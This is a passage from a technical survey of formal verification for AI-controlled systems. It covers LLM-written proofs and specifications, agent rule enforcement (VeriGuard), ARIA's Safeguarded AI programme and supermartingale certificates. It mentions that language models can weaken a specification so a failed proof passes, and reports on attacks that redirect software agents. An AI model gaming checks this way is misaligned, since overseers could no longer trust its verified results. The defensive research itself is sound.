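The combined system is guaranteed to agree with the table at every grid point. An aircraft is usually between these points, where the network could still give a different advisory. An earlier version of the method, which Christensen and colleagues describe, used a network verifier to cover whole regions between the grid points, but only for τ = 0 and one fixed pair of speeds.

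Agreement with the table also does not prove that the aircraft will avoid each other. Teuber and colleagues report that researchers had shown the original ACAS X proposal to be unsafe in some cases before anyone replaced its table with a network. A Safety Net would exactly reproduce any such error in its table.

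## Pipelines in which a language model writes the formal artefacts

A Safety Net lets an untrusted network propose an advisory and overrules the advisory when it is wrong. Developers can use a large language model in much the same way. The model drafts a program, a specification or a proof, and a conventional checker accepts or rejects it. In the earlier pipelines, specialists wrote most of these by hand.

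Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that proofs suit language models especially well. A model may write nonsense, but the proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again. This works because a proof comes with a precise statement of what it should prove. Other drafts leave more for people to judge:

| The language model drafts | A checker can establish | People still have to judge |
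|---|---|---|
| a proof | that it proves the stated theorem | whether the theorem is the one they need |
| a program | that it satisfies its specification | whether the specification covers everything important |
| a specification | that it does not contradict itself | whether it matches what they meant |
| a model of a machine | that the model has certain properties | whether the machine behaves like the model |

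### Java code with three verifiers

"Vibe coding" means describing a program to a language model in ordinary words and accepting the code it produces with little review. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a pipeline that adds formal checks to vibe coding. The language model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes only Java, and fixed translation programs derive the formal texts from the Java code. The team had the model write Java because there are hundreds of millions of public Java files, but only a few hundred in RoboChart, the robot modelling language that the pipeline uses.

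One round of the pipeline works as follows:

1. The language model writes a controller from a numbered list of requirements. It starts with the overall structure and fills in the details later.
2. Simple checks test whether the code compiles, whether every requirement has some code assigned to it, and whether the code uses only permitted constructs.
3. A translator extracts a RoboChart state machine from the Java code.
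4. Templates generate a Dafny specification from the Java code, and two more formal texts, one for the model checker FDR4 and one for Isabelle, from the state machine.
5. The three verifiers examine their texts, and an audit rejects claims that are trivially true.
6. Each failure becomes an instruction that refers to particular lines of Java, and the language model edits the code.

The translator recognises a state machine by its form, so the controller must consist of nested if-else statements. The outer statements check the current mode, and the inner ones list the possible transitions in order of priority. The controller cannot use many modern Java constructs because the translator has no rule for them.

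Wei and colleagues tried the pipeline on three published designs. SRanger is a ground robot that turns away from obstacles, the Last Response Engine is a safety controller for an autonomous underwater vehicle, and the Chemical Detector is a robot that searches for the source of a gas leak.

| | SRanger | Last Response Engine | Chemical Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 23 | 51 | 81 |
| Operating modes | 3 | 4 | 13 |
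| Lines of Java | 221 | 613 | 618 |
| Dafny verifications | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Isabelle lemmas | 10 | 20 | 9 |

Dafny checks one transition at a time. A typical claim is that if the condition for entering a mode holds, the controller ends up in that mode. This fails if a higher-priority transition can take the controller elsewhere. FDR4 explores the whole state machine and establishes that it never deadlocks (reaches a state where it can do nothing more) or diverges (continues internal activity forever without a visible step). Isabelle proves that the state machine never deadlocks, and also proves several invariants, by reasoning symbolically instead of listing states.

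FDR4 needs finite ranges, so the team limited variables that resemble yes-or-no values to 0 and 1. Every FDR4 check then took only seconds. This limit is harmless for a variable that has only two values, but it would remove most of the behaviour of a variable with a wider range. Suppose a robot counts failed attempts and, after the third, enters a mode it cannot leave. If the counter can only be 0 or 1, FDR4 never reaches that mode and reports no deadlock.

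The verifiers can also use different definitions of deadlock. One controller of the Chemical Detector has a final mode in which it does nothing because its work is over. Dafny and FDR4 accepted this, but Isabelle's proof failed because no operation covered the final mode. The pipeline then prompted the language model to add a step that leaves the robot idle in that mode. The original behaviour was harmless, but the proof succeeded only after this change.

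### Do the descriptions agree?

No proof shows that the Java code, the Dafny text, the FDR4 model and the Isabelle theory describe the same controller. Wei and colleagues can trace each formal element back to a line of code and reproduce the same texts from the same code, but they acknowledge that neither establishes that the texts mean the same as the code. A script of about 4,400 lines extracts the state machine that FDR4 and Isabelle both work from, so an error in the script could affect both. Scott and colleagues, by contrast, produced a separate bisimulation proof for every monitor they translated into C.

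Agreement would still not be enough, because the templates' claims come largely from the code they are meant to check. Suppose the underwater vehicle is required to avoid obstacles closer than 10 metres, but the language model writes 1 metre in the code. The generated contract would then contain the same wrong number, and the controller could pass every verifier. The requirement would also count as covered, because the coverage check detects missing code but not incorrect code.

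The verifiers' feedback changed the result in the experiments. In 15 runs, five per design, the language model always produced code that passed every check within two or three rounds. The automated stages of a run took between 1.6 and 14.6 minutes. In another 15 runs, the team hid the verifiers' results from the language model, which stopped once its code compiled and the translations succeeded. All 15 programs failed at least one verifier.

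A third experiment allowed only one attempt with no feedback, and none of the 30 programs passed. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because all ten SRanger programs contained a name that clashed with a reserved word, which is not a hazard. None of the ten Chemical Detector programs compiled, but when the verifiers' results were hidden, four of five compiled and passed every translation stage at the first attempt. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so the single-attempt programs may have come from less detailed instructions.

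### Keeping the safety argument up to date

A regulator cannot learn from verifier reports alone why a robot is safe, so engineers write an assurance case, a structured argument that divides a safety claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. Wei and colleagues name assurance cases as a next step for FORGE. FORGE's models also lack probabilities.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems without a language model. Its example is a robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store. The robot slows down above one radiation level and stops above a higher one, then waits for someone to retrieve it. FDR4 checks the logic of a RoboChart model, and PRISM calculates the probabilities of different mission outcomes in a Markov chain.

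When a PRISM property or result changes, a program regenerates the corresponding part of the assurance case. People still link the RoboChart results by hand. Abeywickrama and colleagues also want monitors to reopen a claim during operation if an assumption fails or confidence drops below a set level, such as 0.95, but they have implemented only the design phase. Such links matter more when a language model rewrites the code in every round, because a proof about an earlier version may no longer apply.

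### Rules for software agents

A language model can also be the decision-maker, as in a software agent that sends emails, queries databases or operates websites through tools. No one can write down a transition system for everything such an agent might do, but a pipeline can instead check each action against a rule, as a post-posed shield does. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) generates such rules from ordinary language.

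Given the rule that an agent may not send emails to addresses outside the company, a language model writes a Python function, called a policy, that receives the recipients and returns "allow" or "deny". It also writes the conditions that the function must satisfy. A validation step lists ambiguities for the user to settle, such as whether a subsidiary counts as part of the company. If no user is available, another component picks the most plausible reading. The system then generates tests and corrects the policy until it passes them.

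Finally, Nagini, a verifier for Python, tries to prove a statement of the form {before} program {after}. For the email rule, this could be

$$\{\textit{recipients is a list}\}\ \ \textit{policy}\ \ \{\textit{allowed} \rightarrow \textit{every recipient is in the company}\}$$

It means that, given a list of recipients, the policy finishes and allows the email only if every recipient belongs to the company. Before the agent sends each email, a language model reads the recipients from the agent's data and passes them to the policy.

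Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard with four language models on a benchmark of attacks that try to redirect an agent. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in about 50 to 64 percent of cases on average. None succeeded with VeriGuard, but none succeeded either when a language model checked whether each action complied with the rules. Agents completed more of their legitimate tasks with VeriGuard than with this check, 67.3 percent compared with 51.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85.1 compared with 68.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.

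How the system responded to a violation had a large effect on these figures. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ending the whole task stopped every attack, but the agent completed no tasks. When the system told the agent which rule it had broken and asked for a new plan, the agent completed 62.1 percent of tasks, but 11.9 percent of attacks still succeeded. When the system also blocked the offending tool call, no attacks succeeded and the agent completed 63.3 percent of tasks.

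VeriGuard was also tested on deciding which users could see which parts of a hospital's patient databases, and made no errors. On a benchmark of web tasks, it caught at least 99 percent of forbidden actions, but the rules permitted 5 to 9 percent of the actions it blocked.

These results provide little evidence about the value of the proof, because when Miculicich and colleagues added the stages one by one, the attack success rate reached zero before they added formal verification. The proof covers all inputs to the policy, including ones that no benchmark contains, but it does not cover the language model that supplies those inputs. The *Seaquest* shield did not have this problem because its inputs came directly from the simulator.

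A solver can answer a narrower question without any statement of what a good policy is. In 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA used a logic solver to decide whether a changed permission policy allows something new. In logical terms, the question is whether some request *r* satisfies

$$\textit{new}(r) \land \neg\,\textit{old}(r)$$

Suppose the old policy lets an agent read every file in a project folder and write only to its "reports" subfolder. If a new policy allows writing anywhere in the project, a solution exists, such as writing to the settings file, and a person can decide whether to permit it. If the new policy only narrows read access to two subfolders, no solution exists because the agent gains no new permissions. The comparison cannot show that the old policy was already too permissive.

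### Proofs about software that already exists

Proofs about whole programs used to be rare because people had to guide them step by step. Yang and Holvoet gave up on proving their interpreter correct because of the effort required. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem that removes much of this labour. Anthropic's language model Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries.

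All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it large numbers of generated inputs. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to the library. If the program crashes, the test has found a bug. Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests into theorems:

$$\forall x:\ \textit{size}(x) < 64\ \text{MB} \ \rightarrow\ \textit{program}(x)\ \text{exits normally}$$

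The theorem covers every input *x*, not just the ones a test tries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the conditions. "Exits normally" rules out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions. The program runs as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, an openly published processor design. The proof assistant Rocq checked every proof. Because the theorems concern machine code, they don't depend on the compiler being correct, whereas VeriPhy relied on CakeML's correctness proof for compilation.

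The proofs total 180 million lines, or about 750,000 per entry point (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). OpenNET's Russian report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes a program with 18,000 machine instructions whose proof takes about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. The whole project took a few weeks, during which Claude found and repaired hundreds of bugs that years of testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

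The 239 entry points are the ones Claude proved correct. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for programs that Claude could not prove correct, so the success rate cannot be calculated from this figure alone. Each proof covers only the code its entry point runs, so other parts of the same library may still contain bugs.

Other teams have reached targets of similar difficulty. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents verified xv6, a small teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 183 per machine instruction. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof about a complete Linux program on x86, the processor family in most desktop computers and servers. The x86 instruction set is harder to model than RISC-V, so Anthropic's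 proofs may not be limited to RISC-V for long.

In Theorem's *lf-lean*, AI systems translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from Rocq into Lean, another proof assistant, and proved the translations correct. Theorem puts the human work at about two days, compared with an estimated 2.75 years by hand.

For robot pipelines, this mainly reduces the work of showing that code matches its specification. The interpreter that moved the warehouse robots is a plausible candidate for such a proof. Modelling the world still takes about as much work as before. Anthropic and Theorem could start from existing tests, and "does not crash" means the same for every library. Even if the corridor robot's software were proved never to crash, its battery could still run out halfway home. To rule that out, someone has to model the battery and check the model against a real one.

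### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models because proofs have become easy to produce. They discuss a case in which Claude Opus 5.5 wrote formal models of an Anthropic software kit, which led to 16 sets of code changes that fixed bugs. They accept that the bugs were real but point out that such an exercise does not show that the code is correct, because a proof covers only its own model and specification.

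Language models increasingly write the specifications too. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (Wang, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to turn written requirements into formal properties, which are passed to the verifier ESBMC. The requirements can be worded more flexibly than in FRET's restricted English, but the model can mistranslate them.

The email policy shows how a specification can be too weak. A policy that denies every email satisfies the condition above, just as a robot that never moves satisfies VeriPhy's 2018 theorem. Adding the converse, that the policy allows every email whose recipients all belong to the company, rules out the deny-all policy. Any policy that finishes running would satisfy an even weaker condition, such as "the result is either allow or deny".

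Repeated correction can make the problem worse, because a developer may be able to get a failed proof to pass by weakening the specification instead of fixing the program. After a failed proof, VeriGuard may change the policy or its conditions, and the language model that revises the conditions sees the current policy. Miculicich and colleagues therefore say that the user must check that the final conditions express what the user intended.

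FORGE initially produced empty claims without any such pressure. Its templates generated a Dafny condition and an Isabelle invariant that were both simply "true", and the verifiers accepted them. Wei and colleagues strengthened the templates and added the audit, which looks for these two patterns. A claim that is weak in some other way could still pass. *DafnyCert* (2026) addresses the strength of Dafny specifications more generally.

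The code and the specification are less likely to contain the same mistake if different authors write them. Wei and colleagues cite Clover, a tool that compares code, formal annotations and written descriptions with one another. But if one language model writes all three, it may misread the requirement in the same way each time. Axiom, a company that verifies software in Lean, sometimes takes its specification from an independent authority instead. Anthropic did the same when Claude proved that the compression code in the Linux kernel follows RFC 1950, the published standard for its file format.

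When new code should behave like old code, a program can derive the specification. For its translated textbook, Theorem built a tool that reads each original statement and generates the theorem that any valid translation must satisfy. The language model cannot weaken this theorem, but any mistake in the original becomes part of the requirement. Fuzz tests have a similar limitation, since they check only what their authors thought worth testing.

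Human review is more practical than the size of the proofs suggests, because nobody has to read them. The xv6 team stresses that its result is one precise theorem and that everything depends on that theorem being meaningful. A reviewer has to understand the theorem and the definitions behind it, which can still be hard. FORGE is designed so that developers don't have to read formal models at all, which makes the pipeline easier to use but removes the safeguard of human review.

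A short theorem can be easy to read and still leave gaps. *kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers** examines lean-zip, a compression library verified in Lean. One of its main theorems is

$$\textit{size}(x) < 1\ \text{GB} \ \rightarrow\ \textit{decompress}(\textit{compress}(x)) = x$$

Two functions that return every file unchanged would satisfy this theorem without compressing anything. The theorem also does not specify what happens to a damaged file that *compress* did not produce. A reviewer can find such gaps without reading the proof by asking what else would satisfy the statement.

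Testing the finished program can expose gaps that reviewers miss. A Claude agent ran lean-zip more than 105 million times over a weekend and found no memory errors in the library's own code. It did find two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered, according to jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026). One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs need to run. Similarly, the agents that verified xv6 found 11 bugs in the operating system and one in their own trusted base, in the mathematical model of the processor.

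## The Safeguarded AI programme: world model, specification and certificate

The theorems about xv6 and lean-zip cover only software. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes similar guarantees for an AI system's effects on the world. It defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then provides a proof that the system meets the specification in that model, or a bound on the probability that it does not.

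The earlier pipelines have these components in some form, but Dalrymple and colleagues want them to work even for AI systems that are more intelligent than people. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and they would ideally have society decide by collective deliberation how much risk to accept. The AI system may remain a black box, as long as the verifier can establish the claim about its outputs.

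Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing cannot provide this kind of assurance. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Proofs without a world model would not be enough either, because they can only relate a system's outputs to its inputs, as the single-output properties of the aircraft networks do.

### A controller with a monitor and a backup

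The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, is trying to make the idea practical through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, describes an automated system made up of a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for their combined behaviour. VeriPhy's sandbox has much the same parts.

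On a power grid, for example, an AI system could be the main controller, deciding when batteries charge and discharge. Engineers would switch it on only after a verifier had accepted the certificate. The monitor would then compare the grid's measured behaviour with the world model, and a simpler backup would take over if the two diverged. The certificate must also cover this handover, so the backup must be able to keep the grid stable from every state in which it might take over.

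The specification could limit how much the controller raises the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. Suppose a storm will cause a blackout with probability 0.02 if nobody intervenes. An absolute limit of 0.01 would rule out any controller that cannot halve this risk, even if it makes a blackout less likely. A relative limit would require only that the controller add no more than, say, 0.001 to the 0.02 risk.

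### Bounding the chance of harm with one function

A supermartingale certificate can prove such a bound. It is a function *V* that assigns a number to every state *x* of the system and satisfies three conditions, where *x′* is the next state:

$$V(x) \geq 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[V(x') \mid x] \leq V(x), \qquad V(x) \geq 1 \ \text{ if } x \text{ is unsafe}$$

The middle condition means that *V* does not rise on average from one step to the next. It must hold in every state from which the system continues to run. The probability that the system ever reaches an unsafe state is then at most *V*'s value in the starting state.

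A random walk shows why. A counter goes up or down by one with equal probability at each step. It stops at 0, and 10 is unsafe. Let *V*(*x*) = *x*/10. From any value in between, the average of *V* after the next step is

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{x-1}{10} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{x+1}{10} = \frac{x}{10}$$

so *V* stays the same on average. If the counter starts at 1, the average of *V* over all possible runs is 0.1 at the start and still 0.1 after any number of steps, provided that runs also stop at 10. Let *p* be the probability that a run has reached 10 by then. Those runs contribute *p* × 1 to the average, and the others contribute at least zero, so *p* is at most 0.1. This holds for any number of steps, so it also covers runs of unlimited length.

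In this walk, the true probability equals the bound of 0.1, but a certificate can also give a bound that is far too high. If the counter goes up with probability 0.4 instead of 0.5, *x*/10 is still a valid certificate and still gives a bound of 0.1, although the true probability is about 0.009. Proving the lower figure requires a better function, in this case (1.5ˣ − 1)/(1.5¹⁰ − 1).

Supermartingale certificates extend the idea of an invariant, such as the braking car's ability to stop, to systems with random events. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, points out that this approach does not require a finite abstraction of the system and so may reduce state explosion. The difficulty is then finding a function that serves as the certificate.

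### Learning certificates and joining them

For a robot with a neural controller, a suitable function is usually too complicated to write by hand, so researchers train a second neural network to act as *V*. In the loop Abate describes, a learner adjusts this network until the conditions hold at a set of sample states. A verifier then uses a solver to search the whole state space for a state where a condition fails. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to its samples and adjusts the network again.

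Suppose the learner proposes *V*(*x*) = *x*²/100 for the fair random walk. This function is never negative and equals 1 at 10, and it would imply a risk of only 0.01 for a walk starting at 1. But the solver finds that the average of *V* after one step from 1 is 0.02, twice its current value, so the verifier rejects it. A network counts as a certificate only if the solver proves that no counterexample exists.

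Useful specifications require progress as well as safety. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) introduced a certificate for reaching a target while avoiding unsafe states. Its function *V* is at most 1 at the start and at least λ in unsafe states, and it falls on average by at least a fixed amount at every step until the robot reaches the target. Dividing *V* by λ gives the earlier kind of certificate, so the chance of failure is at most 1/λ. The steady fall rules out wandering forever, because *V* cannot drop below zero. The team trained the controller and its certificate together and tested the method on three control tasks.

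Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) proved in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* that the same certificates imply a stronger bound. On average, each step multiplies *V* by at most γ, a factor below 1, and the robot needs at least *N* steps to reach an unsafe state, so the chance of failure is at most γᴺ/λ. For γ = 0.99, λ = 100 and the step size in their experiment, this lowers the bound from 1 percent to less than 0.15 percent.

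The experiment used nine simulated rooms in a three-by-three grid. An agent had to get from one corner room to the opposite one without touching a wall, despite random disturbances to its movement. A controller trained on the whole task sometimes hit a wall, and the method could not certify it. Žikelić and colleagues then split the task into trips between rooms and trained a controller and a certificate for each trip, with a time limit of four hours.

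| Route | Certified probability of success |
|---|---|
| Whole task at once | none |
| First trip | 72.3% |
| Second trip | 61.5% |
| Third trip | 74.5% |
| Three trips joined | 33.0% |

The probabilities multiply because each certificate holds for every starting point in its region, so the second certificate applies wherever the agent ends up in the first target area.

A guarantee of 33 percent would be useless for a real robot. In the plotted runs, the joined controllers never touched a wall, so they are probably safer than the certificates indicate. Žikelić and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may not be tight and that the algorithm may fail to find a controller. The task also has only two state variables and fully known random disturbances, far fewer unknowns than a power grid has.

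### When the world departs from the model

The certificate for a fair random walk guarantees that the chance of reaching 10 from 1 is at most 10 percent, but if the counter actually goes up with probability 0.6, the chance is about 34 percent. In *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) developed a monitor that looks for evidence of such an error while the system runs.

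Their example is a robot that approaches a target in small steps and, according to the model, slips backwards one time in four. An unexpected slope makes slips more frequent. A single slip proves nothing, so the monitor keeps a score, called its wealth, that starts at 1. With the highest permitted stake, each slip multiplies the wealth by 1.75 and each forward step multiplies it by 0.75. If the model is right, the average multiplier is

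$$0.25 \times 1.75 + 0.75 \times 0.75 = 1$$

The wealth is then a supermartingale, so the argument that bounded the risk of harm also bounds the risk of a false alarm. If the wealth starts at 1 and the monitor raises an alarm when it reaches 100, the probability of a false alarm is at most 1 percent, however long the robot runs. If the robot slips three times in four, the wealth typically grows by about 42 percent per step and passes 100 within about 14 steps.

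In experiments, the monitor detected changed conditions effectively, and it found local problems better when it gave more weight to recent observations and nearby states. Its guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure that an alarm comes in time. An alarm also means that the model has probably failed, so a proof that relies on the same model adds little assurance for a backup controller.

### How ARIA changed the programme

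The original thesis of early 2024 had both a technical and a political aim. ARIA wanted to show that advanced AI could be economically useful under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". It planned to give £18 million to a single organisation for the machine learning this would require. It also set aside £5.4 million for ten teams to prepare applications, with a second phase of £8.4 million to follow (ARIA, 2024).

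In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine learning grant. David Dalrymple, the programme's director at the time and the first author of the 2024 proposal, explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). General-purpose AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon gain many of the necessary abilities without ARIA's help. He also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have won the grant. The £18 million went to the programme's other main task, an open-source toolkit that AI agents can use to build models and specifications and check proofs.

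Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI systems might not become openly available. ARIA therefore dropped the second phase of applications, while existing projects continued to their planned end.

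One of those projects, SAILS, concerns the supply of medicines. Its team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test systems. This is useful preparation, but none of the application projects appears to have published a demonstration of an AI controller operating under a certificate, so the programme's central idea remains untested in a real industrial setting.

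Much of the theoretical work continues. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active projects led by Abate, by Giacobbe and by Radu Calinescu, who also led the work on DeepDECS.

The new applications are more like the software proofs in the previous section. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) offers £20 million for three to six "blue teams" that build and verify security-critical software and one independent "red team" that attacks it. Each eight-week cycle has six weeks for building and proving, one for the attack, and one for reviewing the results and choosing the next target. Dalrymple had suggested a formally verified firewall for connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure. ARIA planned to start the first projects in September 2026, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gave 31 October as the next deadline for further blue teams. The programme is due to end in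 late 2027.

### The precedent: a helicopter that resisted attack

ARIA's main evidence that verified software can withstand attackers comes from HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes three 18-month phases in which researchers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry pilots. A team of professional attackers had access to the documentation and source code but could attack only remotely. The programme assumed that the hardware was correct.

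Before the quadcopter was rebuilt, the attackers made it ignore its operator in flight, crashed the operator's computer and took control of the quadcopter themselves. The researchers replaced much of its software with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved that the code was free of memory errors, that the quadcopter discarded every message without valid credentials, and that every valid message it received eventually reached the motor controller. After six weeks, the attackers had not found a way to break in.

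The second phase included unverified software, since few manufacturers can replace all their software at once. A verified operating system kernel called seL4 separated a camera application from the flight-critical code. This time, the attackers started with full control of the part of the system that ran the camera application. They destroyed the application while the quadcopter was flying but could not break out of that part or disturb the flight. The helicopter also resisted attack, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

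In the third phase, the researchers added a verified monitor that overrides other software if the vehicle is about to leave a permitted area. The monitor kept the helicopter inside that area even when a dishonest maintenance worker or a manipulated camera had introduced malicious code.

These results are impressive, although they come from people involved in the programme, and Fisher has since become ARIA's chief executive. The results support ARIA's turn to cybersecurity more directly than its original aim. Memory safety and the separation of programs are properties of code, and the attackers could reach the vehicles only through that code. The proofs did not depend on predicting the weather, other aircraft or the behaviour of an AI controller.

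### The dispute over world models

Dalrymple and colleagues themselves raise the objection that the world may be too complex and chaotic for anyone to model accurately enough.

One reply is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is proved safe for *n* steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

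$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With ε = 0.001, the guarantee is about 90 percent for 100 steps but only 37 percent for 1,000. This accurately reflects the model's weakness, but a controller that runs for months would need an extremely small ε. Someone also has to justify that value with evidence from outside the proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that this ability would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because a plan can succeed by avoiding whatever the planner finds hard to predict, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything the system might cause. A model hidden in a neural network would also be of little use to human auditors.

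Their strongest reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. People can then criticise the assumptions, and a monitor like Giacobbe and colleagues' can test some of them during operation. But an explicit assumption can still be false, and the reply does not show that a useful guarantee will be possible in every setting.

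Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft and cars. For systems that interact with the economy or an ecosystem, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write the world model as a program, which experts would then audit. They doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and understandable, so they propose allowing a whole set of possible behaviours and proving safety for all of them. This avoids having to predict what a pedestrian will do, but if the set includes jumping in front of the car at any moment, it may be impossible to prove that a moving car is safe.

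Harm is also hard to define. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about borderline cases. Forbidding advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using measurable substitutes for harm, several specifications at once, or formulas in which a trained network identifies concepts that nobody can define exactly. With the last option, the proof depends on the network identifying those concepts correctly.

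For narrower tasks, people can write usable specifications, such as a limit on the toxicity of a new molecule. ARIA acknowledges that even a specification for security software may be incomplete and that its writers may overlook real attacks, so ARIA pays for a red team. Ammann expects people to concentrate on auditing specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs. She also wants affected groups to help decide which risks are acceptable.

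The third objection is that formal verification takes too much work. According to Fisher and colleagues, verifying seL4's 10,000 lines of code took about 480,000 lines of proof and 11 person-years, compared with two person-years to design and write the kernel. ARIA replies that AI can now do much of this work, with a proof checker to catch its errors. It cites a 2025 benchmark in which language models wrote verified programs for 82 percent of specifications in Dafny but 27 percent in Lean. Claude's proofs about open-source libraries have since gone much further.

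That progress concerns ordinary software. For physical systems, Abate still sees an acute need for methods that scale to complex models. Evaluating a learned certificate from samples alone avoids the computationally demanding solver, but gives a statistical guarantee instead of a proof.

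## The cases compared: what passes between stages and what expressive power costs

Each of the eight cases contains at least one link that nobody has proved. The table names the one with the least support.

| Case | Kind of model | Specification language | Final guarantee | Weakest link | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robots (vGOAL) | finite transition system, Markov chain | CTL, PCTL | the robots never choose a state they believe to be unsafe | the running interpreter takes the same steps as the model | a SAT solver for single results, people for the schedule |
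| Synthesised supervisors | finite game against the environment | GR(1) | the robot keeps reaching its goal if failures eventually stop | conversion of the strategy into a state machine | forced failures in simulation, test flights |
| Shields | finite game, Markov decision process | safety formulas, risk limits | no violation, or in some versions a limited risk, whatever the learner does | the abstraction covers everything the environment can do | developers, or sampled data |
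| DeepDECS | Markov model with measured error rates | PCTL | a minimum probability of a safe run in the model | error rates in use match those in the tests | test data, or an accuracy monitor |
| VeriPhy | hybrid program | differential dynamic logic | safety at every measurement while the physics monitor passes | sensors and motors meet their specification | safety margins, test drives |
| Aircraft networks | two moving aircraft and a ReLU network | invariants, conditions on single outputs | no near-collision, for some networks only | pilots and intruders behave as assumed | researchers' judgement |
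| AI-written code and proofs | the program, or a state machine extracted from it | Dafny contracts, theorems | the code satisfies the theorem for every input | the theorem expresses what people need | human reviewers |
| Safeguarded AI | mathematical model of part of the world | quantitative safety specification | a bound on the probability of harm (planned) | the world model is accurate enough | experts, and a monitor during operation |

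For the warehouse robots and the supervisors, the weakest link is between two formal objects, a program and a description of what it should do. A proof could establish that the two match, and AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. In the other six cases, one end of the weakest link is something outside mathematics, such as a pilot's behaviour or a customer's intention, so evidence for the link has to come from measurement or judgement.

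### What each kind of link passes on

Proved equivalence preserves the most between stages, because the robots' rules satisfy a CTL formula if and only if the warehouse model does. For PCTL, Yang and Holvoet need probabilistic bisimulation, a stricter relation in which related states must also have equal probabilities of moving into each group of related states. A robot that docks successfully 99 times in 100 and one that succeeds half the time can be bisimilar in the ordinary sense but not in the probabilistic one.

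With one-way refinement, a safety proof for the abstract model also holds for the real system, but a counterexample might not. A crash in the abstract model may belong to a run that the real system could never produce, so Teuber and colleagues check each counterexample again with the exact formula.

A statistical estimate passes a number and a confidence level to the next stage. If a network makes no errors on *n* independent test inputs, its error rate is below *p* with 95 percent confidence when (1 − *p*)ⁿ is at most 0.05. This takes 2,995 inputs for *p* = 0.001 and about ten times as many for *p* = 0.0001. The estimate covers only conditions like those in the test.

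A condition that a monitor checks at runtime has no such number. Engineers who install VeriPhy's physics monitor know that the proof applies as long as the check passes, but they don't know in advance how often the check will fail. One advantage of a monitor over test data is that it examines the run in progress.

Human judgement comes with neither a numerical measure nor an alarm. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues cite two rules from Singapore's driving handbooks: drivers should leave a one-metre gap when passing a parked vehicle, and they must not cross a solid double white line. A car can obey both on an empty road, but if someone has parked in a narrow lane beside such a line, the car must break one of the rules or stay behind the parked vehicle. A synthesis tool can report that no controller satisfies both rules and also makes progress, but a person has to decide which rule to break.

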